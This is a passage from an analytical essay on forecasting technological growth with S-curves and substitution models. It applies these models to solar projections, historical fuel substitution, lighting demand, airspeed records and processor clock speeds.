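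The forecasts for 2050 reflect this. In the August 2026 working paper, Wagenvoort and colleagues put wind at 4–17 petawatt-hours a year, a fourfold range, compared with 16-fold for solar. The thesis gives the same range for wind, but its upper limit for solar is about 60% higher, so that limit is sensitive to details of the analysis. Even the working paper's upper limit for solar is more than three times the useful energy the world consumes today. The method uses only a technology's past growth, not costs, competitors or demand, so evidence about future energy demand could narrow the range.

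A forecaster can also leave the ceiling open and ask what a particular outcome would require. The thesis does this for a scenario from the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, in which solar capacity reaches 24,200 gigawatts (GW) by 2050. Solar will probably miss the scenario's milestones if its ceiling is below about 25,000 GW and reach them early if its ceiling is higher. This turns an uncertain forecast into a more specific question about whether there will be demand for that much solar power.

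The logistic curve may not fit every measure of use. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito studied about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries and found that their spread was not logistic when the measure included how intensively people used them. For example, the number of homes with electric light stops growing when every home has it, but each home can keep using more light.

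Pooling technologies can also mislead. The version of the Oxford study that Farmer presented at the Santa Fe Institute covered 47 technologies and used the Gompertz curve, which the version with 120 technologies found to be strongly biased. The thesis explains how such a mistake can happen. The average of many logistic curves with different speeds and starting dates looks like a Gompertz curve, even if none of the individual curves does.

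### Scenarios in which solar stopped accelerating

The best-known forecasts that levelled off too early are the solar projections in the IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook*. The researcher Auke Hoekstra plotted the yearly installations projected in each edition's main scenario, known at the time as the New Policies Scenario, against actual installations. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes the chart as showing that each edition projected yearly installations would stay at about their current level. Installations then grew rapidly, and the next edition projected that they would stay at the new, higher level.

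In 2018, the IEA projected that yearly solar installations would fall to 90 GW by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). It now expects the world to add about 3,600 GW of solar between 2026 and 2031, according to Solarserver's *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt* (2026). That is an average of 600 GW a year, more than six times the 2018 projection for 2035.

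These scenarios held yearly solar installations constant, which makes total capacity grow in a straight line rather than level off. On an S-curve, yearly installations stop rising only at the inflection point, so each edition implied that solar had just reached the middle of its curve.

Other analysts have found the same pattern over a longer period. pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) describes a study of the editions from 1993 to 2022, which found that even the most progressive scenarios vastly underestimated solar, while the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate. The IEA was therefore much better at projecting total demand than at projecting which technologies would supply it. Total demand is easier to project because it changes slowly and does not depend on any one technology.

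The IEA replies that these scenarios were never forecasts. *Understanding the World Energy Outlook scenarios* (2019) describes the main scenario as a way to "hold up a mirror" to policymakers' current plans, without predicting how those plans will change. *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2025) repeats that the agency has no long-term forecast. The 2026 edition adds that in the agency's most cautious scenario, new technologies tend to grow more slowly than in recent years.

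This is a fair answer to anyone who treats the scenarios as predictions, but it doesn't fully explain the errors. If governments plan to end a subsidy, a scenario based on current plans should include a slowdown. But government policy can't justify a cost assumption that is out of date when it is published. In a 2017 study with the International Renewable Energy Agency, the IEA assumed large solar plants would cost $1 per watt in 2030, a price that plants in the United States had already reached in 2017.

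Wagenvoort suggests that ceiling bias helps explain why official projections have been too low. It may explain some S-curve forecasts, but it is a weak explanation for the IEA's projections, because they come from a large model of the energy system, not from an S-curve fitted to past installations.

### Extending an exponential too far

The opposite mistake is to assume that early growth will continue unchanged. The same 2017 study allows a comparison of the two mistakes. It put solar capacity at 228 GW in 2015 and average growth over the previous 26 years at about 43% a year, yet the IEA's main scenario had capacity rising in a straight line to 1,800 GW in 2050.

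| Method of projecting from 2015 | Solar capacity in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Straight line to 1,800 GW in 2050 | About 630 GW |
| Continued growth of 43% a year | About 5,800 GW |
| Actual capacity | About 1,850 GW |

The straight line was too low and the exponential too high, each by a factor of about three. Capacity grew by about 26% a year, so the growth rate fell sharply while the amount installed each year kept rising. Extending the exponential to 2030 would give about 50,000 GW. The IEA expects the world to have about 9,710 GW of renewable capacity of all kinds by then, according to Infobae's *La capacidad de renovables subirá un 57 % entre 2026-2031* (2026).

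Wagenvoort's bias-corrected projection may be a milder case of the same error. It puts solar capacity at 9,035 GW in 2030, almost five times its 2024 level, which would require adding about 1,200 GW a year on average. Even if other renewables stay at their 2024 level of 2,726 GW, the IEA's forecast total leaves only about 7,000 GW for solar. The IEA has underestimated solar before, so its forecast doesn't rule out the projection, but annual additions would now have to rise rapidly to reach it.

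A change in payment rules can lower solar installations for a year or two at any stage of the growth curve, so such a drop is weak evidence of how much solar power the world will eventually use. Infobae reports that the IEA expects additions of all renewables to fall by 11% in 2026, to 733 GW, after 21 consecutive record years. The fall is largely due to China, where new solar installations dropped by 55% in the first nine months of 2026 after the government replaced fixed prices for solar power with competitive auctions. If a forecaster fitting a logistic curve to renewable capacity took the fall as the inflection point, the estimated ceiling would be twice the capacity at the end of 2025, or roughly 11,000 GW. The IEA expects the world to reach that level by about 2032, with growth continuing.

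## How does demand continue when one technology replaces another?

The IEA's record is a reason to forecast total demand separately from the technologies that supply it. Substitution models describe only how an old and a new technology divide a market, and the size of the market is forecast separately. This separation explains how a technology's output can collapse while people use more of the service it provided.

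### The Fisher–Pry model

The best-known substitution model comes from Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*. They assumed that a new technology that has won a few percent of a market will go on to win the rest along a logistic curve. The same curve results if the new technology's output, N, always grows faster than the old technology's output, O, by a fixed margin k. The ratio between them then grows exponentially:

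N/O = exp(k(t − t0))

Here t0 is the date when the two outputs are equal. If the new technology's share of the market is f, the old technology's share is 1 − f, so N/O equals f/(1 − f). This gives the model's usual form:

f/(1 − f) = exp(k(t − t0))

Solving for f gives a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. Total market size cancels out of the ratio, so the model applies to growing and shrinking markets alike. A forecaster needs only k and t0, which avoids the problem of estimating a ceiling from early data. But the 100% ceiling is an assumption, and Modis (2024), in *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century*, notes that Fisher and Pry warned that some substitutions stop early because part of the market is "locked".

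f/(1 − f) is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Marchetti and Nakicenovic, 1979) reproduces a chart of the oxygen furnace replacing older ways of making steel, in which the American and West German data lie along the same line. The paper also cites the economist Edwin Mansfield, who studied 12 industrial innovations and argued that firms adopt an innovation faster if it is more profitable and more slowly if it requires a larger investment. In the model, faster adoption means a larger k.

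### Why the old technology peaks while the service grows

Suppose that use of a service grows at a continuous rate of 3% a year, and that a new technology goes from 10% to 90% of the market in 20 years. The ratio f/(1 − f) rises from 1/9 to 9, which is an 81-fold increase, so k is ln(81)/20, or about 0.22. The old technology's output is the total multiplied by 1 − f. Because f follows a logistic curve, 1 − f shrinks at the rate k·f, so:

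growth rate of the old technology's output = 0.03 − k·f

The old technology's output therefore peaks when k·f equals 0.03, when the new technology's share is about 14%. The table sets total use of the service at 100 in the year the new technology has 10% of the market.

| Year | New technology's share | Total use of the service | Old technology's output | New technology's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
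| −10 | 1% | 74 | 73 | 1 |
| −5 | 4% | 86 | 83 | 3 |
| 0 | 10% | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 5 | 25% | 116 | 87 | 29 |
| 10 | 50% | 135 | 67 | 67 |
| 15 | 75% | 157 | 39 | 118 |
| 20 | 90% | 182 | 18 | 164 |

The old technology peaks at about 91, less than two years after year 0, when it still supplies 86% of the market.

A forecaster in year 0 with data only on the old technology would see its output rise from 73 to 83 to 90, with a smaller gain each time. A logistic curve through those three points has a ceiling of about 102, so the forecaster would conclude that demand was nearly saturated. But use of the service passes 102 within a year and reaches 182 by year 20. By year 10, the old technology's output has dropped by a quarter, and the forecaster might decide that people no longer want the service. An analyst who counted only the use of last year's AI models could make the same mistake.

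Watching only the new technology is also misleading. Use of the service grows at 3% a year throughout, but the new technology's annual output growth falls from about 25% in year −10 to about 5% in year 20, which looks like a slowdown in demand.

Some forecasters need to predict the old technology's output, for example to decide when to close a factory. MacRae tested several methods on 25 declining technologies in *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies* (2018). The logistic and Bass models were the best of four diffusion models, but over short horizons a straight line through the last three observations did as well or better.

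The timing of the peak depends on how fast the service grows relative to the substitution. If the service grows at rate g and the substitution rate is k, the old technology's output peaks when the new one's share reaches g/k. If g is larger than k, the old technology's output never falls, even though its share shrinks towards zero.

### More than two competitors

Marchetti and Nakicenovic, of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, treated wood, coal, oil, natural gas and nuclear power as technologies competing for one market. The Fisher–Pry model cannot describe such a market on its own, because the shares would generally not add up to 100% if every fuel followed its own logistic curve.

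They solved this by having most fuels follow logistic curves, rising for new fuels and falling for old ones, and giving the remaining market share to one fuel. That fuel is the oldest one still gaining share, which is about to pass from growth to decline.

In this example, the ratio of A's share to the rest of the market halves every decade, while the same ratio for C doubles. B has the remaining share.

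| Year | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 75% | 5% |
| 10 | 11% | 79% | 10% |
| 20 | 6% | 77% | 17% |
| 30 | 3% | 67% | 30% |

Suppose technology B is replacing A when a newer technology, C, arrives. B gains share as long as A loses it faster than C gains it, then declines once C gains share faster than A loses it. B's peak therefore depends on when C arrives and how fast it spreads, and can't be predicted from B's early growth alone.

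The model also needs a rule for when B begins its own logistic decline. Marchetti and Nakicenovic track y = ln(f/(1 − f)), where f is B's share. If that share were logistic, y would be a straight line. They wait until the curvature of y is smallest relative to its slope, when B is closest to a logistic decline. From then on, y follows a straight line with the slope it has at that moment, and the next-oldest fuel takes the remainder. They chose this rule because it matched past substitutions and did not derive it from a theory of how fuels compete.

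Marchetti and Nakicenovic's model assumes that new energy sources do not affect fuels already in logistic decline. When they raised nuclear power's assumed share in 2000 from 6% to 10%, the forecast for natural gas changed a lot, the one for oil changed slightly, and the one for coal did not change. The result for coal follows directly from their assumption, though they called it "refreshing, if unexpected".

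### How the energy forecasts fared

Marchetti and Nakicenovic applied the model to about 300 historical cases and reported consistently good fits. A new fuel took about 100 years to go from 1% to 50% of the world market, and wars and depressions seemed to have little lasting effect on market shares.

They also ran a hindcast, fitting the curves to data from 1900–1920 and comparing them with the next 50 years. The largest error they reported was about 7 percentage points, for natural gas, which had only a 2% share in 1920. This is impressive, but the test was not blind, because they had already seen the later data when they designed the rules. The model also cannot predict the arrival of a new fuel, although leaving out nuclear power made no difference in this test because it was still tiny in 1970.

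Forecasts of the real future went much worse. Devezas, LePoire and colleagues (2008), in *Energy scenarios*, compared Marchetti's forecasts for the end of the twentieth century with the actual shares of world energy:

| Fuel | Forecast share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | 25% | 37% |
| Natural gas | 52% | About 25% |
| Coal | 10% | About 25% |

The main fuels had kept nearly constant shares since the mid-1980s instead of continuing to replace one another. Modis dates the first deviations from the model to the mid-1960s, a decade before the original data ended. For years, supporters of the model expected them to disappear, and IIASA was still publishing an unchanged version in 2002.

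Marchetti and Nakicenovic argued that neither politics nor the oil price rises after 1973 would change the rate of substitution. The energy researcher Vaclav Smil, whom Devezas and colleagues cite, thinks that many forces began reshaping the energy system after 1973, and points to the revival of coal and the troubles of nuclear power. Another weakness was that the model treated all uses of energy as one market. It projected that oil would virtually disappear from West Germany by 2000, which led Marchetti and Nakicenovic to wonder what cars would run on. Natural gas could replace oil in a boiler much more easily than in a car, so it could not easily take over a large part of the oil market.

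Devezas and colleagues tried to fix the model by adding energy efficiency as a competitor. For example, if the service is a warm house, insulation can replace some of the fuel. They measured efficiency by economic output per unit of energy, which rose about 45% worldwide between 1970 and 2000. If output per unit of energy has risen 1.5-fold and a fuel supplies 45% of energy, they count the fuel as supplying 30% and efficiency as supplying the other 15%. They also combined oil and gas into one competitor. With these changes, substitution appears to continue after the mid-1980s.

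The idea is reasonable, but output per unit of energy is a crude measure because it also rises when people spend more of their income on things that take little energy to produce, even if no machine becomes more efficient. The later part of the curve is also weak evidence, because Devezas and colleagues took it from official projections to 2020 that already assumed stable fuel shares and rising efficiency.

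Modis rejects the efficiency adjustment because it relies on estimates of economic output. He combines coal with oil, because they are the most polluting fuels, and starts the data in 1965. The combined share then declines along a nearly straight line. Two different ways of grouping the fuels can therefore restore the pattern. This makes either fit less convincing, since anyone who can choose the competitors after seeing the data has a good chance of finding straight lines.

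The forecasts in Modis's study, which used data up to 2020, are a better test. Modis predicted that in 2025 the world would use 332 exajoules (EJ) of coal and oil and 160 EJ of natural gas (1 EJ is about 278 billion kilowatt-hours). The actual figures were 367 EJ and 151 EJ, according to Energy Institute data that DB2 (2026) quotes on an investment forum. Coal and oil together had grown instead of shrinking, and gas had grown less than he expected. His forecast that solar would overtake wind after 2024 did much better. Solar overtook wind in 2025, with 10.1 EJ compared with 9.8 EJ, according to DieselNet's *Energy Institute releases 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026).

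### Falling shares and falling quantities

Coal use grew even as coal's share of world energy consumption fell from 39% in 1965 to 27% in 2020, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *World Energy Consumption, 1965-2020*. Total consumption had to grow by 44% to offset that drop in share, and it more than tripled.

The year 2025 is an even clearer example. Fossil fuels' share of energy supply fell to a record low of 86.2%, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (2026). Yet coal, oil and gas use all reached record highs, as did wind, solar, hydro and nuclear power, according to the Energy Institute's chief executive, quoted in Dalrymple (2026). According to DieselNet's figures, renewables other than hydropower added 3.3 EJ, more than any single fossil fuel, but coal, oil and gas together added 6.0 EJ. Fossil fuels' share fell because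 their use grew by about 1.2% while total supply grew by 1.7%.

The formula for the old technology's peak helps explain why the use of old fuels keeps growing for so long. If a new fuel takes 100 years to go from 1% to 50% of the market, k is about 0.046. Marchetti and Nakicenovic found that world energy use grew by about 2.2% a year until the Second World War. At that rate, use of an old fuel facing a single new one would keep growing until the new fuel had nearly half the market.

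Some researchers conclude that the world has never had an energy transition. Resources for the Future's *The New Climate Math* (2018) describes the past 200 years as a series of additions, with new fuels used on top of old ones. Fressoz's *There has never been a true 'transition' away from coal, oil* notes that wood still supplied twice as much energy as nuclear power in 2024. Ted Nordhaus's *Has There Really Never Been An Energy Transition?*, from the Breakthrough Institute, replies that traditional biomass, such as wood, has fallen from almost all the world's energy in 1800 to about 5%, that the population is now about eight times larger, and that rich countries have almost entirely stopped using traditional biomass. The two sides mostly agree on the facts. The quantity of fuel matters for predicting carbon emissions, but changes in share are more useful for predicting which technology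 will supply additional demand.

Substitution can also reverse, which a Fisher–Pry model with a constant k cannot produce. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) reports that a 50% rise in US gas prices led power companies to switch back to coal, and US coal consumption grew by 10% in 2025. According to Business Today's *Global coal demand to hit 8.94 billion tonnes in 2026* (2026), the IEA had expected world coal demand to fall in 2026 but now expects it to rise by 1.2%, largely because the closure of the Strait of Hormuz disrupted gas supplies.

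All these figures measure the energy going into the system, not the service people want. According to the Energy Institute's review, an electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol car. If electric cars did half of all driving and used exactly a third as much energy per kilometre, they would account for only a quarter of the energy that cars use. A forecaster who measured substitution by energy would greatly underestimate how far the new technology had spread, and might mistake falling energy use for falling demand for travel.

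### Product generations that enlarge the market

A new product can take customers from its predecessor and also attract people who never wanted the predecessor. The Fisher–Pry model includes only the first effect. Norton and Bass (1987) modeled both effects together in *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution for Successive Generations*.

Suppose that m1 people would eventually use the first generation of a product if no other came out, and that the second generation appeals to m2 more. F1 is the fraction of the first group that would have adopted by now, and F2 is the corresponding fraction for the second generation, counted from its launch. Both follow the Bass model. The numbers of users are:

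first generation = m1·F1·(1 − F2)

second generation = F2·(m2 + m1·F1)

If m1 is 100 million, m2 is 50 million, F1 is 0.8 and F2 is 0.3, the first generation would have had 80 million users without a successor. The second generation takes 30% of them, or 24 million, and adds 15 million new users. That leaves the first generation with 56 million users and the second with 39 million, for a total of 95 million. Eventually the first generation has no users and the second has 150 million.

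Adding the two formulas gives a total of m1·F1 + m2·F2. The users who move between generations cancel out, so once everyone in the first group has adopted, the total grows only if the newer generation attracts additional people. A third generation that appealed only to existing users would replace the second without increasing the total. Whether successive generations produce steady growth depends on how many people each one adds and when, which is the subject of envelope curves.

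Michalakelis and colleagues (2009) applied a model of generation substitution to second- and third-generation mobile phones in several European countries and reported fairly accurate forecasts. Estimating m2 before the second generation goes on sale is much harder, because there are no sales data to fit.

The original model also does not distinguish people who upgrade from people who skip the old generation, as *A Generalized Norton–Bass Model for Multigeneration Diffusion* explains. The 24 million in the example could include both. This matters for revenue because people who upgrade have bought two products and people who skip have bought only one, so the same number of users can mean very different sales.

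### When does demand persist?

The history of lighting shows that one requirement for demand to survive a change of technology is a close substitute. *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2012) describes how gas replaced candles as Britain's main source of light between the 1810s and about 1850. Gas lamps did the same job as candles, used half as much energy for the same light, and reduced the risk of fire.

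The substitute also has to become cheap enough. Electric bulbs went on sale in the 1880s, but gas companies responded with a much better lamp, and electric light did not become cheaper than gas light until the 1920s. It began to dominate the market only around then.

Growth was especially fast because many people had less light than they wanted. Most poor households could not afford to install gas pipes. Kerosene lamps cost much less to install, so from the 1860s poorer families could use far more light. Kerosene never supplied more than a fifth of the market, but it brought in customers gas had not reached. These customers are like the additional users in the Norton–Bass model.

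Fouquet and Pearson estimated the price and use of light in Britain over three centuries. The last column is their price multiplied by their figure for use per person. All amounts of money are in 2000 prices.

| Year | Price per million lumen-hours | Income per person | Lumen-hours used per person | Spending on light per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £8,000 | £1,750 | 1,100 | £9 |
| 1850 | £2,600 | £1,500 | 13,000 | £34 |
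| 1900 | £250 | £3,200 | 255,000 | £64 |
| 1950 | £18 | £5,400 | 3,100,000 | £56 |
| 2000 | £2.50 | £17,000 | 13,000,000 | £33 |

Between 1900 and 2000, spending per person on lighting fell by about half while use per person rose about 50-fold. An analyst who measured demand by spending would have concluded that demand for light peaked around 1900. These estimates imply that total use grew more than 40,000-fold between 1800 and 2000, compared with 25,000-fold in the same researchers' 2006 study, so the exact multiples are uncertain.

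Elasticities measure how strongly use responds to price and income. Fouquet and Pearson estimate that lighting in the 1890s had a price elasticity of −1.4 and an income elasticity of 3.3, meaning that a 1% fall in price raised use by about 1.4% and a 1% rise in income raised it by about 3.3%. In the 2000s, the elasticities were −0.6 and 0.3. If prices fell by 2% a year and incomes rose by 2% a year, use per person would grow by about 9% a year with the 1890s elasticities, but by less than 2% with those of the 2000s.

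The estimates are rough. Fouquet and Pearson calculated elasticities over 50-year windows, dropped some implausible results from the mid-nineteenth century, and acknowledge that the pattern could come partly from their method. But a simpler calculation also supports the pattern. If both elasticities had always been 1 in size, use per person would have grown less than 60-fold in the nineteenth century and about 500-fold in the twentieth. It actually grew about 220-fold in the nineteenth century and about 50-fold in the twentieth.

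This matters for forecasts that assume constant elasticities. Fouquet and Pearson discuss a 2010 study in which Tsao and colleagues extrapolated past behaviour and found that the world's use of light could grow tenfold by 2030 as LEDs made it cheaper. Such an extrapolation is more plausible for countries where people still lack good lighting than for rich ones. *Lessons from energy history for climate policy* (Fouquet, 2016) finds that British demand for energy services in general responded most strongly to income at middle levels of development.

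A service saturates when people have as much of it as they want, so that neither higher incomes nor lower prices lead them to use much more. In the substitution example, the service's growth rate would then be zero. The old technology would decline as soon as the new one arrived, and the new one would level off at the amount people already used. A better successor could still make the service cheaper, but people would not use more of it.

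British lighting came close to this in the last quarter of the twentieth century, when total use was fairly flat. But filament bulbs had barely improved since the 1930s, so the lack of a better technology may have been part of the reason. Demand had largely stopped responding to income (an elasticity of 0.2 in the 1990s) but still responded to price (an elasticity of −0.8). Use began to grow again after much more efficient compact fluorescent bulbs spread in the 1990s.

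## When do successive S-curves add up to continued growth?

Growth depends on how the technologies combine, as well as on the size and timing of each successor. A new technology may add to the earlier ones, replace them or multiply their effects, and it must contribute much more to sustain growth in some of these cases than in others.

### Sums and products

The table covers four technologies that grow along logistic curves with inflection points in years 1, 3, 5 and 7 and a growth rate k of 2 per year. It shows their total if every ceiling is 1 and if the ceilings are 1, 4, 16 and 64. The last column treats the four as techniques that each eventually multiply capability by four, from a starting level of 1. The logarithm of each technique's multiplier follows its logistic curve.

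| Year | Sum, all ceilings 1 | Sum, ceilings 1, 4, 16, 64 | Product, each technique ×4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 6.6 | 16 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 27 | 64 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 77 | 216 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 85 | 255 |
| 12 | 4.0 | 85 | 256 |

With equal ceilings, the total rises by about 1 every two years. This is linear growth, so the percentage growth rate falls even though successors keep arriving on time.

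For a sum to grow exponentially, each successor must be larger than the last by a constant factor. If successive technologies spaced two years apart have ceilings of 1, 4, 16 and 64, the total grows about fourfold every two years in the middle of the series, or doubles each year on average. By the end, the newest technology supplies three-quarters of the total, so a single disappointing successor would break the trend.

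Exponential growth is easier to sustain when the techniques' effects multiply, because each technique only has to match the proportional effect of the one before. If a new technique arrives every two years and each one quadruples capability, capability doubles each year on average. If no technique follows the fourth, capability levels off at 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 256 times its starting level.

The energy from coal and gas adds, because a country can burn both. Lamps mostly replace one another, so the best available efficiency is the highest ceiling so far rather than the sum of the ceilings. A new lamp raises that efficiency only if its own ceiling is higher. The efficiencies of a power station and a lamp multiply, so doubling both gives four times as much light from a tonne of coal.

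Capability can level off even if new techniques never run out. If successive techniques multiply capability by 4, 2, 1.41, 1.19 and so on, with each multiplier the square root of the previous one, the total gain never exceeds a factor of 16.

Growth also depends on the time between techniques. A logistic curve with a k of 2 takes about 2.2 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. If the fourfold techniques arrived every six years instead of every two, capability would barely change for more than half the time, and the average doubling time would be three years. Someone looking at the data during one of these pauses could not tell whether it was the final plateau. The same is true at year 10 in the table, when a fifth technique might or might not be on its way.

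### A theorem about staggered S-curves

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, proved a theorem about products of S-curves as part of an argument, which they also fitted to AI data, that progress could soon level off. Their Theorem 3.1 multiplies together n logistic curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − nα)

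Here x is time, α is the spacing, which must be at least 2, and σ(u) is 1/(1 + exp(−u)), a logistic curve with a ceiling and steepness of 1. Each curve represents one component of capability, such as the base model or its ability to reason. The theorem covers three periods:

- Before time 0, f stays within a factor of five of an exponential with growth rate n.
- Between time 0 and the last inflection point, f is roughly exp(−(α/2)(n − x/α)²).
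- After the last inflection point, f lies between 1/4 and 1, so it can at most quadruple from then on.

This pattern arises because the components are multiplied together, so their growth rates add. A logistic curve with a steepness of 1 grows at a rate equal to the fraction of its ceiling it has not yet reached. A component far below its ceiling therefore adds about 1 to the total growth rate, and a saturated one adds almost nothing, so the total is roughly the number of components not yet saturated. The approximation for the middle period gives a similar growth rate, n − x/α.

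With four components spaced 4 time units apart, the growth rate falls from about 4 at time 0 to 3 at time 6, 2 at time 10, 1 at time 14 and 0.1 at time 18. Ge and colleagues describe progress as continuing exponentially until the last inflection point, but with a base that shrinks over time. On a logarithmic chart, this growth starts to bend away from a straight line when the first component saturates.

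In the earlier example of fourfold techniques, by contrast, average growth stayed steady until the last technique. Each technique's multiplier started at 1, so it had no effect before its turn. In the theorem, every component starts close to zero and grows from the outset, so even the one that saturates last contributes to early growth. This is an odd way to represent inventions, since a technique that nobody has thought of would already be lowering capability. The formula that Ge and colleagues fitted to AI data avoids this by multiplying the base model's capability by 1 plus a term for reasoning, which leaves capability unchanged before reasoning models exist. The theorem's steady decline in growth therefore doesn't necessarily apply to their fitted model.

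The theorem also takes the number of components as given, so the final plateau is an assumption rather than a result. With five components instead of four, early growth would be faster and the plateau would come later, and there is no mathematical reason to choose four over five. Early data cannot determine the number either, because four components with a steepness of 1 and a single component with a steepness of 4 both start out growing at a rate of 4.

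Ge and colleagues write that their model must level off unless there are significant breakthroughs, and they leave it to people who know the field to judge how likely a breakthrough is. They consider the multiplication plausible because reasoning cannot work without a strong base model and greatly increases what such a model can do, but they say this assumption needs much more testing.

### Envelope curves

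Forecasters in the 1960s used envelope curves, which run along the tops of successive technologies' S-curves, to project growth beyond the limits of any one technology. Ayres promoted the method, and Jantsch (1967) covered it in *Technological forecasting in perspective*, a review for the OECD. Gonod (1990), in *Technological Forecasting*, still listed Ayres's 1969 textbook among the basic works in the field.

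Hetman's *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 report for NATO's aerospace advisory group, describes how to forecast from successive S-curves. The forecaster chooses a function, such as travelling fast, and plots the S-curve of each technology that has performed it, then draws a smooth curve, the envelope, that touches all of them and extends it into the future. On a logarithmic scale the envelope is often a straight line, although Hetman expected it to bend eventually into an S-curve too.

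The method assumes that technological development has inertia and that a new system takes over before the old one exhausts its possibilities. Its advantage is that the forecast can keep rising even when the current technology is about to level off. But the forecaster has to assume that an unidentified successor will arrive. Hetman presented the envelope as a way to anticipate substitution by "emerging or unknown technologies". One of the report's charts runs from express trains and cars through aircraft and chemical rockets to nuclear rockets and interstellar spacecraft.

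Some of Hetman's contemporaries thought envelope curves could even help them detect coming breakthroughs. Hetman doubted that the method was making progress, because the literature had repeated the same examples for a decade. Famous examples are also weak evidence, because they come from technologies that had successors and leave out those that stalled for good.

Gonod wanted forecasters to consider constraints before drawing an envelope curve. Some constraints are absolute, such as the laws of nature, while others apply only to a particular process, so a new process may remove them. There are also economic constraints, because people must be willing to pay for the improvement. Gonod concluded that an envelope curve cannot forecast a breakthrough, and that the details a forecaster collects while drawing one may be more useful than the curve itself.

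Ayres later became less confident that growth would continue. In *Turning point* (Ayres, 2006), he recalled his defence of envelope curves and called inertia the strongest argument for expecting economic growth to continue. But he judged that most drivers of past growth, such as specialisation, trade and the movement of unpaid work into the paid economy, were close to exhaustion in rich countries. The efficiency with which Americans turned fuel into useful work had improved most before 1970. He concluded that American growth was almost certainly slowing and could soon stop.

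The American economy has nevertheless kept growing, apart from recessions, in the 20 years since. Forecasting a slowdown because each known source of growth is nearly used up is therefore no safer than extrapolating the aggregate trend. Such a forecast assumes that no new sources will appear, as Theorem 3.1 does by fixing the number of components.

### The airspeed record

The airspeed record shows an envelope forecast succeeding and then failing. The first official record, set in 1906, was 41 km/h. The record had risen to 275 km/h by 1920, and a piston-engined Messerschmitt reached 755 km/h in April 1939. Propeller aircraft were then near their limit. By 2017, the fastest piston-engined one had reached only 855 km/h in level flight, a gain of 13% in 78 years.

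Jet aircraft set the next speed records. A British Gloster Meteor reached 976 km/h in 1945, a Fairey Delta 2 reached 1,822 km/h in 1956, and a Lockheed YF-12A reached 3,332 km/h in 1965. In July 1976 a Lockheed SR-71, an American reconnaissance aircraft, flew at 3,530 km/h, which is still the official record for crewed jet aircraft 50 years later.

A forecaster in 1939 who extended the speed record's 5.4% annual growth since 1920 would have predicted about 3,000 km/h for 1965. That is only 11% below the actual record, even though reaching that speed required a type of engine that had not set any records by 1939. The forecast's accuracy depended partly on the starting date, since extending the faster growth from 1906 to 1939 would have given about 7,800 km/h.

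The same method failed when applied from 1965. The record had grown by 6.5% a year since 1945, and another 20 years at that rate would have taken it to about 11,700 km/h. Instead, it rose by a total of only 6% after 1965 and then stopped.

One of Hetman's charts shows that knowing a physical limit would not have prevented this mistake. Its logistic curve for the speed of American combat aircraft has a ceiling of about 28,000 km/h, the speed needed to orbit the Earth. By the chart's formula, these aircraft would have reached about 23,000 km/h by 2020. The ceiling was real, but the jet speed record stopped at an eighth of it.

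Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog essay, describes the record as three or four generations of technology. It says growth ended because ramjets, which compress incoming air by their own forward motion, reached a limit at around 3,500 km/h, and because there was a lack of economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. The second explanation is stronger, because the X-7, an uncrewed American ramjet test vehicle, had already exceeded 4,600 km/h in the 1950s.

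The X-15, a rocket plane, carried a pilot at 7,274 km/h in 1967, which is faster than the jet record. It doesn't count towards that record, so part of the plateau comes from how the category is defined. An envelope for the fastest a person has travelled by any means would continue through rockets to spacecraft, but an airline could learn very little from it about its next aircraft.

Concorde also had proposed successors. In the early 1970s, Aerospace magazine discussed hydrogen-fuelled airliners that would fly at three times its speed and, in the more distant future, rocket-propelled transports. No airline has flown either. Concorde retired in 2003, and airliners now fly at about the speed they did in the 1960s.

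### Computing after clock speeds stalled

Computing had already passed through several technologies by the time processor clock speeds stalled. Ayres writes that, around 1940, Bell Telephone Laboratories worried that the electromechanical relays in telephone exchanges would use huge amounts of electricity by the 1960s. Its search for a switch that used less power led to the transistor. Transistors, and the integrated circuits that followed in 1958–1959, also turned out to solve a problem that people were only beginning to recognise, the unreliability of vacuum tubes.

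A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it completes per second. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, ran at about 740,000 cycles a second, and its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion, or 3.8 GHz, in November 2004. Clock speed grew by about 30% a year over those 33 years, then almost stopped growing. Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz version of the Pentium 4 in October 2004, and its fastest desktop processor in 2023 had a top speed of 6 GHz, compared with the more than 400 GHz it would have reached at the earlier growth rate.

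Heat was the main obstacle. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to

C · V² · f

where C is its electrical capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock speed. For decades, smaller transistors worked at lower voltages, so engineers could raise the clock speed without making each square millimetre of the chip much hotter. By the mid-2000s they could not lower the voltage much further, because transistors designed to switch at very low voltages leak current even when they are off.

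Engineers responded by putting several processors on one chip. If they lower the clock speed by 20% and can also lower the voltage by 20%, power falls to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about half. Two such processors use about as much power as one at full speed and can do 1.6 times as much work if the work can be divided between them. Intel began selling desktop chips with two processors in 2005.

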